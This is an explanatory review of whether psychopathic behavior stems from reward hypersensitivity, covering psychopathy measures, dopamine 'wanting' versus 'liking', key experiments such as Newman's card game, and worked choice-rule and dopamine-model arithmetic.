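# Reward Hypersensitivity and Approach Dominance as an Explanation of Psychopathic Behavior

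## What do psychopathy, approach motivation and reward response mean?

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that combines callousness and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial conduct. The modern concept goes back to the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) described patients who seemed confident and well adjusted at first but whose conduct over time revealed a deep emotional disturbance. The review *Psychopathy* (2021) puts its prevalence at about 1% of the general population and up to 25% of prisoners, and attributes it to genetic and environmental influences.

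Most theories attribute psychopathy to a lack of something, such as fear, empathy or guilt. A rival account attributes it to an unusually strong attraction to rewards such as money, sex, status or drugs, which outweighs any fear or concern for others the person may feel. Comparing these accounts requires defining some terms first, because "psychopathy" and "reward" each cover several things that researchers measure separately.

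### Psychopathy as a set of graded traits

According to *A Bayesian Account of Psychopathy*, clinicians' ratings and self-report questionnaires both suggest that psychopathy lies on a continuum with normal personality, so "a psychopath" is technically a misnomer. The term is still used as shorthand for someone who scores above a conventional cut-off.

The best-known cut-off for psychopathy comes from the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed for use with prisoners. A trained rater usually interviews the person, reads the institutional files, and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40. A total of 30 or more commonly counts as psychopathy. *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* explains that some researchers lower the cut-off to about 25 when they have no interview, because ratings from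 files alone can come out slightly low for high scorers.

Statistical analysis sorts the items into two correlated factors. Factor 1 contains the affective-interpersonal traits: shallow emotion, lack of remorse, grandiosity and conning. Factor 2 contains the impulsive-antisocial traits: impulsivity, irresponsibility, a need for stimulation and early, persistent rule-breaking. In a manual for a later questionnaire, *Operationalizing the Triarchic Conceptualization of Psychopathy* (2010), the psychologist Christopher Patrick links Factor 1 to narcissism, low empathy and aggression as a means to an end. He links Factor 2 to sensation seeking, hot-tempered aggression, and alcohol and drug problems. *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy* notes that the two factors correlate in opposite directions with negative emotion. Lilienfeld and colleagues, quoted in *Personality disorders and violence*,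 call it "no longer defensible" to rely on a total score, which combines both factors.

The PCL-R depends on case files, so it is usually used in prisons and jails. For people outside, Scott Lilienfeld and Brian Andrews built the Psychopathic Personality Inventory (PPI), a questionnaire that has 154 statements in its revised form. Respondents rate each statement, such as "If I really want to, I can persuade most people of almost anything," on a four-point scale from false to true. Seven of the eight subscales fall into two groups. The first, fearless dominance, combines social confidence, calm under stress and a taste for danger. The second, impulsive antisociality, combines poor planning, rebelliousness, a habit of blaming others and ruthless self-interest. The eighth subscale, coldheartedness, belongs to neither.

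The two halves of the PPI correspond only partly to the two halves of the PCL-R. The impulsive-antisocial traits match reasonably well. Some researchers also match fearless dominance with Factor 1, as *The association between interoception and psychopathic traits* does, but this match is much looser. Patrick interprets fearless dominance as a measure of boldness, while Factor 1 mostly measures callousness, and someone can be confident, calm and adventurous and still care about other people. Patrick also cites a large study in which PPI scores predicted PCL-R totals with a correlation of only 0.43, so either score accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. A brain finding that holds for one instrument may well not hold for the other, even if both results are correct.

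Both instruments combine traits that Patrick, Fowles and Krueger (2009) separate in *Triarchic conceptualization of psychopathy*. Their model distinguishes boldness (social dominance, emotional resilience and venturesomeness), disinhibition (a general weakness of impulse control) and meanness, which they define as "aggressive resource seeking without regard for others". The definition of meanness matters for the dispute about reward because it combines strong pursuit of something with a lack of concern for others, and researchers cannot tell from a high meanness score alone which of the two accounts for it.

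The ingredients of psychopathy vary fairly independently. On Patrick's short scales, meanness correlates at about 0.4 with disinhibition and about 0.2 with boldness, while boldness and disinhibition hardly correlate at all. They may also have different causes. Patrick cites twin studies that point to one set of causal factors behind disinhibition and another behind boldness and meanness. He suggests that disinhibition comes from weakness in the prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, regions that guide and restrain behavior, and that low fear underlies boldness and contributes to meanness. *A meta-analysis of childhood maltreatment in relation to psychopathic traits* reports that childhood maltreatment correlates more strongly with the lifestyle and antisocial traits than with the affective and interpersonal ones. For the affective traits, the correlation with general maltreatment was only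 0.11. An unusually strong drive for reward could therefore explain why some people are impulsive and break rules without explaining why they are callous.

Many studies of psychopathic traits test students or community volunteers, most of whom have never been to prison. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* explains that the PPI suits these groups because it puts little weight on crime, which is rare among them. If the traits are continuous, comparing ordinary people who have more or less of them is a sensible way to study psychopathy. But a trend among volunteers may not extend to a prisoner who scores 32 on the PCL-R. Some researchers try to recruit people with a wider range of traits. For *A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory*, Dickison, Neo and colleagues (2026) advertised in Dunedin, New Zealand, for people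 with criminal convictions, school expulsions or drug problems, and for people who were charming and good at conning others.

### Wanting a reward and enjoying it

The reward account centers on the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that is part of the ventral striatum. It receives dopamine, a chemical messenger, from neurons in the midbrain. In the 1980s most researchers thought dopamine was the brain's pleasure signal. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024), two University of Michigan researchers who shared that view at the time, describe what changed their minds.

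Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so experimenters can gauge their enjoyment without making them work for a reward. Berridge and his colleagues used a neurotoxin to destroy 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the neighboring dorsal striatum. The rats stopped eating, drinking and pursuing any rewards, but when sugar solution reached their mouths through a tube, they licked their lips as before. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more keenly, but they showed no extra pleasure in it.

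According to Robinson and Berridge, dopamine supplies incentive salience, or "wanting", which is the pull that a reward, or a sign of one, has on behavior. "Liking" is the pleasure of having the reward. The distinction also holds in people. Patients with Parkinson's disease, whose brains lack dopamine, give chocolate milkshakes normal ratings even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They said both were worthless but kept pressing the cocaine button more.

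Dopamine neurons also often respond more to a learned cue that predicts a reward than to the reward itself. Learning theorists describe this in terms of prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. A cue that predicts more reward than expected raises dopamine activity, and the absence of a predicted reward lowers it. In brain scans, activity in the nucleus accumbens likewise drops when an anticipated reward does not arrive, according to *Reward Processing and Circuit Dysregulation in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. On both the incentive salience and prediction error accounts, dopamine is a poor measure of enjoyment.

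It is less clear how often wanting and liking diverge in everyday life. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, wanting normally follows the value of the reward, and the exceptions mostly involve drugs, disease or direct interference with dopamine. The distinction still changes what the reward account of psychopathy has to claim. Reward hypersensitivity means an unusually strong response of brain or behavior to reward or to signs that reward is available. A person could have it and get no more pleasure than anyone else from money once they receive it. Hypersensitivity could also result from drug use, because repeated exposure to addictive drugs makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people more reactive, and drug problems are common among people with strong impulsive-antisocial traits. Any study that finds a heightened response in such people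 has to rule out drug use as the cause.

### One trial of the incentive delay task

Researchers most often use the monetary incentive delay task to separate the pursuit of a reward from its arrival. *Trait reward sensitivity and behavioral motivation are associated with connectivity* (Wyngaarden, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) gives the timings for a typical version. A person in a brain scanner sees a shape for one second, indicating whether they could gain $5 or $1, lose $5 or $1, or neither gain nor lose money. After one to three seconds, a white square appears, and they have one second to press a button. A fast enough press wins the money or prevents the loss. The outcome then appears for one second, and the next trial begins after a pause of up to 13 seconds.

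Reward anticipation is the period from the first shape to the white square, before the person has pressed anything. Reward receipt is the outcome at the end. Researchers compare brain activity in trials for money with activity in neutral trials, which involve the same looking, waiting and pressing but nothing to win. The difference is meant to reflect the prospect of money. The comparison is imperfect because people in this study pressed faster when $5 was at stake than when nothing was, so some of the activity during the wait may reflect closer attention or readiness to move.

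Researchers often interpret brain activity during anticipation as "wanting" and the response to the outcome as "liking", as *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* does. This interpretation also calls for caution, because some early studies found activity in the nucleus accumbens in both phases, and a message that one has won $5 gives information as well as pleasure. The task does establish when a person's brain responds unusually, and a theory of excessive pursuit predicts that the difference will appear during anticipation.

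Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual scanning method, tracks changes in blood oxygen. Active brain tissue draws in fresh blood, and the scanner detects the magnetic difference between oxygenated and deoxygenated blood. The signal peaks about five seconds after the neural activity, so responses to events close together overlap. The task varies the pauses between events so that a statistical model can separate these responses and distinguish anticipation of a reward from its receipt. fMRI cannot detect dopamine, so a stronger signal in the nucleus accumbens could come from other inputs to that region.

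Positron emission tomography (PET) measures dopamine more directly. A technician injects a weakly radioactive tracer, and the scanner locates it by the radiation it gives off. Some tracers attach to dopamine receptors. If the person then takes amphetamine, which makes neurons release dopamine, the dopamine competes with the tracer for the receptors, and the fall in tracer binding gives an estimate of how much dopamine was released. A scan takes an hour or more and yields one estimate for the whole period, so it cannot follow a trial that lasts a few seconds. It also shows how the brain responds to a drug, which may differ from how it responds to a chance of winning $5. For these reasons, the best-known test of the reward account, published by Joshua Buckholtz and colleagues in 2010, used both PET and functional MRI.

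### Gray's approach and inhibition systems

The term "approach" comes from the British psychologist Jeffrey Gray, who attributed personality differences to how sensitive a few brain systems are. The behavioral approach system (BAS) responds to signs of reward and moves an animal toward them. A separate fight-flight-freeze system responds to signs of punishment and moves the animal away. The behavioral inhibition system (BIS) becomes active when goals conflict, as when food lies in a place that smells of a predator. It halts the current action, directs attention to the surroundings and to memory, and makes the animal more averse to risk until it retreats or finds a sign of safety, as *Midfrontal conflict theta and parietal P300 are linked to a latent factor* describes. This is the theory as revised in 2000. In the original version, the BIS was the system that responded to signs of punishment,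 as *A Reinforcement Sensitivity Theory of Violent Extremist Propaganda* explains. In older writing on psychopathy, a weak BIS therefore usually means a weak response to threatened punishment.

Psychologists often measure these systems with a questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, but the scores are a weaker measure than the name suggests. Dickison and colleagues point out that the BIS scale has no items about inhibiting behavior and many about worry. In their sample of 231 adults, bold people described themselves on the BAS scale as strongly drawn to reward. But in the planned tests, no psychopathic trait had a reliable link to the electrical brain responses that the team used as markers of Gray's systems, once they corrected for the number of comparisons. A high BAS score shows how people describe themselves and does not measure dopamine.

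### Three explanations for the same act

Approach dominance means that the prospect of reward regularly influences a person's choices more than punishment, risk and harm to others do. For example, a man shows approach dominance if he empties a friend's savings account when he has the chance and habitually makes choices like this. The term doesn't imply a particular cause, and at least three causes would produce the same theft.

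The man may be unusually attracted to the money. His friend's distress and the risk of prison affect him about as much as they would anyone, but his attraction to the money is stronger. This explanation, the reward hypersensitivity account, predicts an exaggerated response while he anticipates a reward and fairly decent behavior when he has little to gain.

His control may be too weak. The money attracts him no more than it would attract most people, but he doesn't stop to weigh the consequences. The relevant trait is disinhibition, which *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits* links to weak inhibitory control and executive functioning. An old and closely related idea is that he fears punishment too little, in which case he would be able to stop but would have less reason to. A man with weak control should also make mistakes when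 no large reward is available, such as pressing a button in a laboratory test when he should hold back.

Or he may care too little about others, so that his friend's welfare hardly matters to him for its own sake. Then an ordinary desire for money is enough to motivate the theft, and he may plan it well and carry it out patiently. The corresponding trait is meanness, which researchers trace to a low capacity for attachment to other people. Such a man would rob his friend as readily for a small sum as for a large one if he expected to get away with it.

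## Where did the idea come from that psychopaths pursue reward too strongly?

The idea that psychopaths pursue reward too strongly grew out of attempts to explain why they seem to learn poorly from punishment. Clinicians had long noticed that psychopaths repeat behavior that has already lost them jobs, marriages or their freedom, and laboratory studies from the 1950s onward suggested that they were slow to learn which actions to avoid. Most researchers attributed this to a lack of fear or a sluggish nervous system. In 1980, two papers used theories based on animal experiments to look for a better explanation, and they reached different conclusions about reward.

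### Weak brakes or a strong pull

In *Arousal, Gray's theory of anxiety, and the etiology of psychopathy*, the American psychologist Don Fowles proposed bodily measures of Gray's two systems. He suggested that the inhibition system (BIS) makes the skin sweat in response to threats, which electrodes detect as a rise in skin conductance, and that the approach system (BAS) raises the heart rate in response to signs of reward. Earlier experiments had found that psychopaths' skin conductance rose less than other people's while they waited for something unpleasant, but that their heart rates responded normally. Fowles inferred that psychopaths have a normal approach system and a weak inhibition system, so they are as drawn to rewards as other people but less deterred by the threat of punishment.

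There was much more evidence that psychopaths have a weak inhibition system than that their approach system is normal. Arnett, Smith and Newman (1997), in *Approach and Avoidance Motivation in Psychopathic Criminal Offenders During Passive Avoidance*, point out that nobody had published a test of how psychopaths respond to reward when there is no risk of punishment.

The second paper, *Disinhibitory psychopathology*, was written by two graduate students at Indiana University (Gorenstein and Newman, 1980). It compared psychopaths with animals that have lesions of the septum, a small structure near the middle of the brain. Rats with this damage keep making a response that used to bring food after experimenters start to punish it. They also do badly when they must hold back for a while to get food. Gorenstein and Newman offered these animals as a functional model based on similar behavior, so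 psychopaths did not need to have the same damage for the comparison to hold.

This comparison made reward part of the explanation, because the rats can't give up a response that was previously rewarded. Joseph Newman's later experiments found something similar in prisoners, who had trouble avoiding monetary losses mainly when the task also let them win money. But Gorenstein and Newman applied the model very broadly, to hysteria, hyperactivity, impulsive personality and alcoholism as well as psychopathy. Many hyperactive children and people with alcoholism are not callous, so whatever they share with psychopaths is more likely to explain psychopaths' impulsive-antisocial traits than their lack of guilt or affection.

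The paper also left open why a psychopath would keep going. He might be unusually attracted to the reward, or he might be no more attracted to it than other people but bad at interrupting himself.

### The card game

In 1987, Newman, Patterson and Kosson published the best-known experiment on this question. Male prisoners, some of them psychopathic by Hare's checklist, played a card game on a computer. The player won or lost a small sum on each card, and could then take another card or quit with his winnings. At first he won on nearly every card. The chance of winning then fell by ten percentage points with every ten cards, until he lost on all of the last ten. If each card is worth five cents, the expected earnings are as follows.

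| Block of ten cards | Chance of winning | Expected gain or loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | +$0.40 | $0.40 |
| 2 | 80% | +$0.30 | $0.70 |
| 3 | 70% | +$0.20 | $0.90 |
| 4 | 60% | +$0.10 | $1.00 |
| 5 | 50% | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| 6 | 40% | −$0.10 | $0.90 |
| 7 | 30% | −$0.20 | $0.70 |
| 8 | 20% | −$0.30 | $0.40 |
| 9 | 10% | −$0.40 | $0.00 |
| 10 | 0% | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |

Someone who stops after the fourth or fifth block leaves with about $1.00, and someone who plays all 100 cards loses about $0.50. The psychopathic prisoners played more cards than the other prisoners and lost more money. The two groups did not differ in another version of the game, in which a record of past results stayed on the screen and players had to wait five seconds after each outcome before choosing again.

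Greed alone is a poor explanation of the first result, because a man who cares more than most about money also has more reason to protect the money he has already won. For reward hypersensitivity to explain why he plays on, the next card must attract him more than it is worth. That is possible if a cue can produce more "wanting" than the value of the reward justifies, as it does in some addicts. The alternative is that he has settled into playing and doesn't notice that he is now losing more often.

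The effect of the forced wait supports the second explanation. Waiting five seconds gives a player time to notice that he has been losing, but it doesn't change the stakes or how much he likes money. The result isn't conclusive, because an urge set off by the sight of a new card could also fade in five seconds.

It is also unclear how widely the finding applies. Vitale and Newman (2001), in *Response perseveration in psychopathic women*, gave the card game to 112 women in prison and did not find the excessive play that psychopathic men had shown. The processes behind psychopathy may differ between the sexes, the PCL-R may identify a somewhat different group among women, or the effect may be less dependable than the early studies suggested.

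### Reward dominance in children and secondary psychopaths

The American psychologist Herbert Quay applied Gray's theory to children with conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggression, theft and rule-breaking. In 1988 he proposed that these children have an overactive approach system, which overpowers the inhibition system when a situation could bring both reward and punishment. This pattern is usually called reward dominance. Unlike Fowles, Quay considered the overactive approach system the main abnormality.

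Tests of his theory in schools partly supported it. For *Response Perseveration and Delayed Responding in Childhood Behavior Disorders*, researchers screened 814 pupils and gave two tasks to 53 of them, who had conduct disorder, attention deficit disorder, both or neither. One task measured whether children would persist with a response after it was no longer rewarded, and the results supported the prediction that those with conduct disorder would. The other rewarded children for waiting between responses, and the groups did not differ. Rats with septal lesions do badly at both kinds of task, so the children with conduct disorder resembled them only on the first. This suggests a problem with giving up a reward rather than a general inability to wait. A later study, *Response Perseveration, Inhibitory Control, and Central Dopaminergic Activity in Childhood Behavior Disorders*, included an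 indirect measure of dopamine activity, but only eight of its children had conduct disorder alone, far too few to establish anything about dopamine in such children.

In 1990, Scerbo and colleagues tested adolescents on a task in which pressing a button for some stimuli won a reward and pressing it for others brought a punishment. The psychopathic adolescents responded to the rewarded stimuli more often than the comparison group did, which Scerbo and colleagues interpreted as greater sensitivity to reward. Arnett and colleagues object that the task mixed reward and punishment throughout, so the number of presses can't show whether an adolescent was more attracted by the reward or less inhibited by the threat of punishment.

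In *The Antisocial Personalities* (1995), the American psychologist David Lykken limited the reward explanation to secondary psychopaths. He had been the leading advocate of the low-fear theory since the 1950s, and he kept it for primary psychopaths, whom he described as having a weak inhibition system and a normal approach system. In his view, secondary psychopaths have a normal inhibition system and an overactive approach system, so they feel fear as other people do but take risks anyway because reward attracts them so strongly. If Lykken is right, a study that mixes the two types could find a modest average increase in reward response that describes neither type well.

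### How the pause led Newman to attention

Newman had helped to bring reward into the debate, but he came to see it as only one example of a broader problem. The card game gave him a reason to, because a short wait was enough to make psychopathic prisoners quit as early as everyone else. They could evidently take account of losses, but didn't do so unprompted. Newman's explanation was that once they are set on a goal, they fail to shift attention to information that bears on whether they should continue.

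*Reflectivity and learning from aversive events* (1993), by Patterson and Newman, divides the process into four stages. First, a person settles into a dominant response set, such as playing cards for money. Second, something unpleasant happens and the person reacts to it. Third, most people adjust by slowing down, but disinhibited people carry on or even speed up. Finally, someone who has stopped to reflect learns what led to the loss, while someone who hasn't is likely to repeat the mistake. Newman called his theory the response modulation hypothesis. In this theory, reward matters because it is good at getting people set on a course of action. The theory does not require an unusual craving for reward, a weak fear of punishment, or any difference in how much a person values either.

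In *Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience in Disinhibitory Psychopathology*, Newman's group later described selective attention as a common mechanism for regulating emotion, thought and behavior. Unlike the reward account, this predicts that psychopaths will overlook information outside their focus even when no reward or threat is involved. In one test, psychopathic participants barely noticed misleading labels that had no emotional content, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Psychologist adds scientific insight to loaded label of psychopath*. Newman says there that psychopaths respond normally to emotions when these are their main focus, but that when they concentrate on something else "they become insensitive to emotions entirely."

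### Testing the rival explanations together

Arnett and colleagues tried to separate weak inhibition, strong approach and poor response modulation in a single experiment. They recruited men from a minimum-security prison in Wisconsin and compared 29 who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R with 29 who scored 20 or less. They limited the planned comparisons to the 13 psychopathic and 19 non-psychopathic men with low anxiety, because many theorists regard a lack of anxiety as typical of the true psychopath.

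Each man had to press buttons as green lights came on above them. For one minute he could only win, earning five cents for every five fast presses. Then a red warning light came on, and for the next minute some of the green lights turned red as he reached for the buttons below them. Pressing a button after its light had turned red cost him 25 cents. He went through this cycle four times while the experimenters recorded his speed, heart rate and skin conductance. The reward-only minute provided a test that the earlier studies lacked, because a man with an overactive approach system should press faster and have a faster pulse even when he can't lose money.

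The psychopathic men showed some evidence of a stronger response to reward. They did not press reliably faster on average in the reward-only minutes, but they sped up more from one round to the next. Their adjusted heart rate was about 94 beats a minute against 91 in the comparison group, but this difference could have arisen by chance. They had more symptoms of drug and alcohol abuse than the comparison group, but the number of symptoms did not correlate with any of the measures, so past drug use is not an obvious explanation for the results.

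When the red warning light came on, the psychopathic men sped up more than the comparison group. The difference was largest in the first round, when the psychopathic men pressed faster and the comparison group slowed down. This is a problem for the reward account because the psychopathic men's stronger response to reward developed only over the later rounds, so it can hardly have caused their failure to slow down in the first. Arnett and colleagues concluded that being set on a reward may be enough to make a psychopath ignore a warning, even if the reward excites him no more than anyone else.

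Fowles's theory got less support. A weak inhibition system should have produced weaker skin conductance responses, but neither skin measure differed reliably between the groups in the planned comparison of low-anxiety men. The psychopathic prisoners showed a clearly smaller response to the warning light only when the analysis also included anxious men. All three explanations implied that the psychopathic men would mistakenly press a red-lit button more often than the other men, but they did not.

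In a second experiment, 64 other prisoners tried to avoid losing money rather than to win it. Each man began with $7.00 and lost five cents whenever he was too slow. In Gray's theory the approach system also drives actions that prevent a loss, so an overactive one should have had an effect here too. The groups did not differ in speed or heart rate, and the low-anxiety psychopathic men made fewer errors than their comparison group, about five compared with eight. When Arnett and colleagues compared the two experiments directly, they found no significant difference in how the groups responded. The samples were also small, so the results do not establish that only the prospect of winning excites psychopaths.

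These findings also fit poorly with Lykken's division. The men with low anxiety responded more strongly to reward, but they most resemble his primary psychopaths, who should have a normal approach system. In *Autonomic responsivity in psychopaths*, a review of studies that used such bodily measures, Arnett considered a theory of motivational imbalance, which concerns the strength of approach relative to inhibition. This theory is similar to approach dominance, and it also leaves open whether approach is strong or inhibition is weak.

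### What people report about their own drive

Questionnaires made it easier to test these theories on many more people. Most studies use the BIS/BAS scales, which Charles Carver and Teri White published in 1994. Wallace, Malterer and Newman (2009), in *Mapping Gray's BIS and BAS Constructs onto Factor 1 and Factor 2*, linked low BIS scores to the affective-interpersonal traits on the PCL-R (Factor 1) and high BAS scores to the impulsive-antisocial traits (Factor 2). This broadly agrees with Lykken if Factor 1 represents primary psychopathy and Factor 2 represents secondary psychopathy. Research on undergraduates has instead found that high BAS scores go with both types and only BIS scores distinguish them. By 2026 the association was familiar enough for Dickison and colleagues to predict that people with higher overall psychopathy scores would score higher on the BAS scale.

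A high BAS score shows that people with these traits see themselves as eager, driven and keen on excitement, and large samples can reveal which traits go with this self-image. The score is much weaker evidence of an overactive brain system. *Personality neuroscience and psychopathology* explains that Carver and White checked their scales against other self-reports, comparing BAS scores with how happy people said they were about an expected reward and BIS scores with how nervous people said they were about an expected punishment. They also produced separate scales for drive, reward responsiveness and fun seeking, although Gray's theory has a single approach system.

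Scores on the fun-seeking scale may correlate with Factor 2 of the PCL-R partly because both cover the same habits. People completing the scale report whether they crave excitement and act on the spur of the moment, and Factor 2 includes need for stimulation and impulsivity. Someone who often acts on impulse would answer "very true" whether they have strong desires or ordinary desires and little restraint. Bodily and brain measures might separate these possibilities, although the electrical recordings by Dickison and colleagues did not.

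## How could a strong drive for reward outweigh real concern for others?

A person who cares about others can still hurt them if something else matters more to him when he chooses. The reward account of psychopathy depends on this being possible, and simple arithmetic shows that the idea is coherent. The same arithmetic shows why questionnaires and button-press tasks have done little to settle whether psychopaths want rewards more strongly or restrain themselves less.

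### The theory as a choice rule

Suppose a man judges an act by the reward it would bring him (R), the punishment or loss he expects from it (P), and the harm it would do to someone else (H). He acts if

aR − bP − cH > 0

where a, b and c are the weights he gives to each. The weight c stands for concern for others, because harm counts against the act even if he will never suffer for it. For an ordinary person, all three weights are 1.

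In the case of the man who could empty a friend's savings account, let R be 10, P be 3 and H be 9. An ordinary person gets 10 − 3 − 9 = −2 and leaves the money alone. If a rises to 1.5, the total is 15 − 3 − 9 = +3, and the man takes it. His friend's loss still counts 9 points against the theft, as it does for an ordinary person, so in this sense his concern is real and reward outweighs it. But he also takes the money if a stays at 1 and c falls to 0.4, because the total is then 10 − 3 − 3.6 = +3.4.

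These two people would choose differently in other situations. A reckless bet has no victim, so a lack of concern for others can't make it more tempting. Eating a colleague's lunch brings a small reward and no punishment, so even a strong drive for reward makes it only slightly more tempting. The table also includes a person with little fear of punishment and a person who is somewhat insensitive to every kind of cost. A person acts if their total is positive.

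| Person | Theft (R=10, P=3, H=9) | Reckless bet (R=10, P=12, H=0) | Petty harm (R=1, P=0, H=2) | Serious harm, no risk of punishment (R=10, P=0, H=12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (all weights 1) | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Strong drive (a=1.5) | +3 | +3 | −0.5 | +3 |
| Little concern (c=0.4) | +3.4 | −2 | +0.2 | +5.2 |
| Little fear (b=0.2) | +0.4 | +7.6 | −1 | −2 |
| Insensitive to all costs (b and c both ⅔) | +2 | +2 | −0.33 | +2 |

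The person with a strong drive is tempted only by the bet, and the person with little concern only by the petty harm. The person with little fear also takes the bet, so gambling alone is poor evidence of a strong drive. Unlike the person with a strong drive, though, he won't do serious harm even when he is sure to get away with it.

Researchers have fitted a similar rule to real decisions. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, asked healthy volunteers to make 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The volunteer always got the money, but in some trials he would take the shocks himself and in others an anonymous stranger would. The shocks were mildly painful, and at the end a computer picked one choice and carried it out. *How peer influence shapes value computation in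 moral decision-making* gives the simplest version of the rule for such choices, in which the value of the more harmful option is

(1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ (kappa) is the person's aversion to harm. Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for money, and someone with a κ near 1 would refuse one more shock even for a huge sum. Crockett and colleagues estimated κ separately for shocks to the volunteer and to the stranger, and added an allowance for people's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains. Their model correctly predicted about 85% of the choices. Volunteers who had taken a placebo were on average willing to give up about 10 pence more per shock to spare a stranger than to spare themselves.

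Like the reckless bet, the trials with shocks to oneself help distinguish a strong drive for reward from little concern for others. With b as the weight of one's own pain and c as the weight of a stranger's, an ordinary person in the table has a κ of 0.5 for both. Little concern for others lowers κ to about 0.29 for the stranger but leaves it at 0.5 for oneself, whereas a strong drive for reward lowers both to 0.4.

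### Why choices alone can't identify a strong drive

Insensitivity to all costs also lowers both values of κ to 0.4, and in the table it leads to the same four decisions as a strong drive. This is true of any choice, because

1.5R − P − H = 1.5 × (R − ⅔P − ⅔H)

and multiplying a total by 1.5 can't change whether it is above zero. A man who wants everything half as much again as other people will therefore make the same choices as a man with ordinary desires who gives every cost two thirds of the usual weight. Choices can reveal how a person weighs punishment and harm relative to reward, but they can't reveal whether the reward weighs more or the costs weigh less.

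This problem matters because some theories of psychopathy propose a general insensitivity to costs. The lapse of attention that Newman proposed amounts to a temporary fall in b and c, which could make a man look greedy on every choice test.

People are also inconsistent, so most models convert the total into a probability of acting. A further number, the inverse temperature, represents how reliably the person picks the better option. If two people are equally reliable, the man with the strong drive, whose total is +3, commits the theft 95% of the time, and the insensitive man, whose total is +2, does so 88% of the time. But an insensitive man who is 1.5 times as reliable also reaches 95%, so the rate of theft alone doesn't distinguish the two. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* (van Maanen and Miletić, 2020) shows that standard models of reward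 learning have this flaw. Choice data determine only the combined effect of reward weight and reliability, so researchers have to fix one to estimate the other. A correlation between a psychopathic trait and "reward sensitivity" could therefore reflect more consistent choices.

Van Maanen and Miletić showed how far this can mislead by simulating a different task. They generated data for 20 imaginary people who had to detect a faint signal, and made one trait affect only how readily each person reported a signal. The usual analysis recovered this link, but when they fixed a different quantity, the trait seemed to correlate most strongly with how noisy each person's perception was.

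Researchers can learn more about the weights if they have an independent measure to compare them with. Pessiglione (2021), in *Computational fingerprinting*, describes a test in which people squeeze a handgrip and earn more money the harder they squeeze. His model has separate weights for money and effort. It also includes some satisfaction from squeezing hard even when no money is at stake, perhaps because it pleases the experimenter, and gives this satisfaction the same weight for everyone. With suitable numbers, the model predicts that a person who is keen on money and a person who doesn't mind effort will both squeeze at 59% of their maximum for a given reward. With no money on offer, the first drops to 29% and the second only to 42%. The test can therefore distinguish them, but only if people share the same baseline satisfaction, because someone desperate to impress the experimenter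 would look like someone who finds effort easy.

Measuring a person's physical response to reward, such as dopamine release, could allow a more direct comparison. Researchers would still need to measure separately how the person responds to negative consequences.

### How dopamine could change both weights at once

The choice rule treats a, b and c as independent, but dopamine may affect several of them together. In *Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL)*, Collins and Frank (2014) based a model on two groups of neurons in the striatum. Dopamine excites the group with D1 receptors, which promotes actions, and inhibits the group with D2 receptors, which suppresses actions.

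For each possible action, the model keeps one number for the evidence in favor (G, for "Go") and another for the evidence against (N, for "NoGo"). When an outcome is better than expected, G rises and N falls, and when it is worse, the reverse happens. Each number changes in proportion to its current size. If both start at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, an outcome one unit better than expected moves G to 1.1 and N to 0.9, and a second such outcome moves them to 1.21 and 0.81. Because of this compounding, differences between good options become especially clear in G, and differences between bad options in N.

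At the moment of choice, each action gets the score

β<sub>G</sub>G − β<sub>N</sub>N

and the action with the higher score is more likely to win. Collins and Frank assume that high dopamine raises β<sub>G</sub>, the weight on learned benefits, and lowers β<sub>N</sub>, the weight on learned costs. In the following example, a person chooses between a risky action with large benefits and costs (G = 3, N = 2.5) and a safe one with small benefits and costs (G = 1, N = 0.2).

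| Dopamine at the time of choice | β<sub>G</sub> | β<sub>N</sub> | Score of risky action | Score of safe action | Chance of choosing risky action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.7 | 1.3 | −1.15 | 0.44 | 17% |
| Medium | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 43% |
| High | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.15 | 1.16 | 73% |

What the person has learned about the two actions is the same in every row. He knows the downsides of the risky action, but this knowledge influences what he does less when his dopamine is high.

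If harm to a friend is among the learned costs, reward can outweigh real concern in the model. Raising the weight on benefits to 1.2 and lowering the weight on costs to 0.8 gives the theft a total of 12 − 2.4 − 7.2 = +2.4. The ratio of 1.2 to 0.8 is 1.5, so this person makes the same choices as someone with an a of 1.5. A strong drive and insensitivity to costs may not be competing explanations, because in this model one change in dopamine produces both.

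However, people learn to count harm to others against an action only if they have experienced that harm as a bad outcome. Someone who has never minded other people's distress would have a low N for cruelty whatever their dopamine level. High dopamine might also interfere with this learning. Collins and Frank suggest that a high background level can hide the brief dips in dopamine that follow disappointing outcomes, so the brain learns less from those outcomes. If a friend's tears normally cause such a dip, a child with persistently high dopamine might learn too little from them and grow up to look callous. This extension of the model is speculative, but it implies that an excessive response to reward in childhood could lead to weak concern for others in adulthood.

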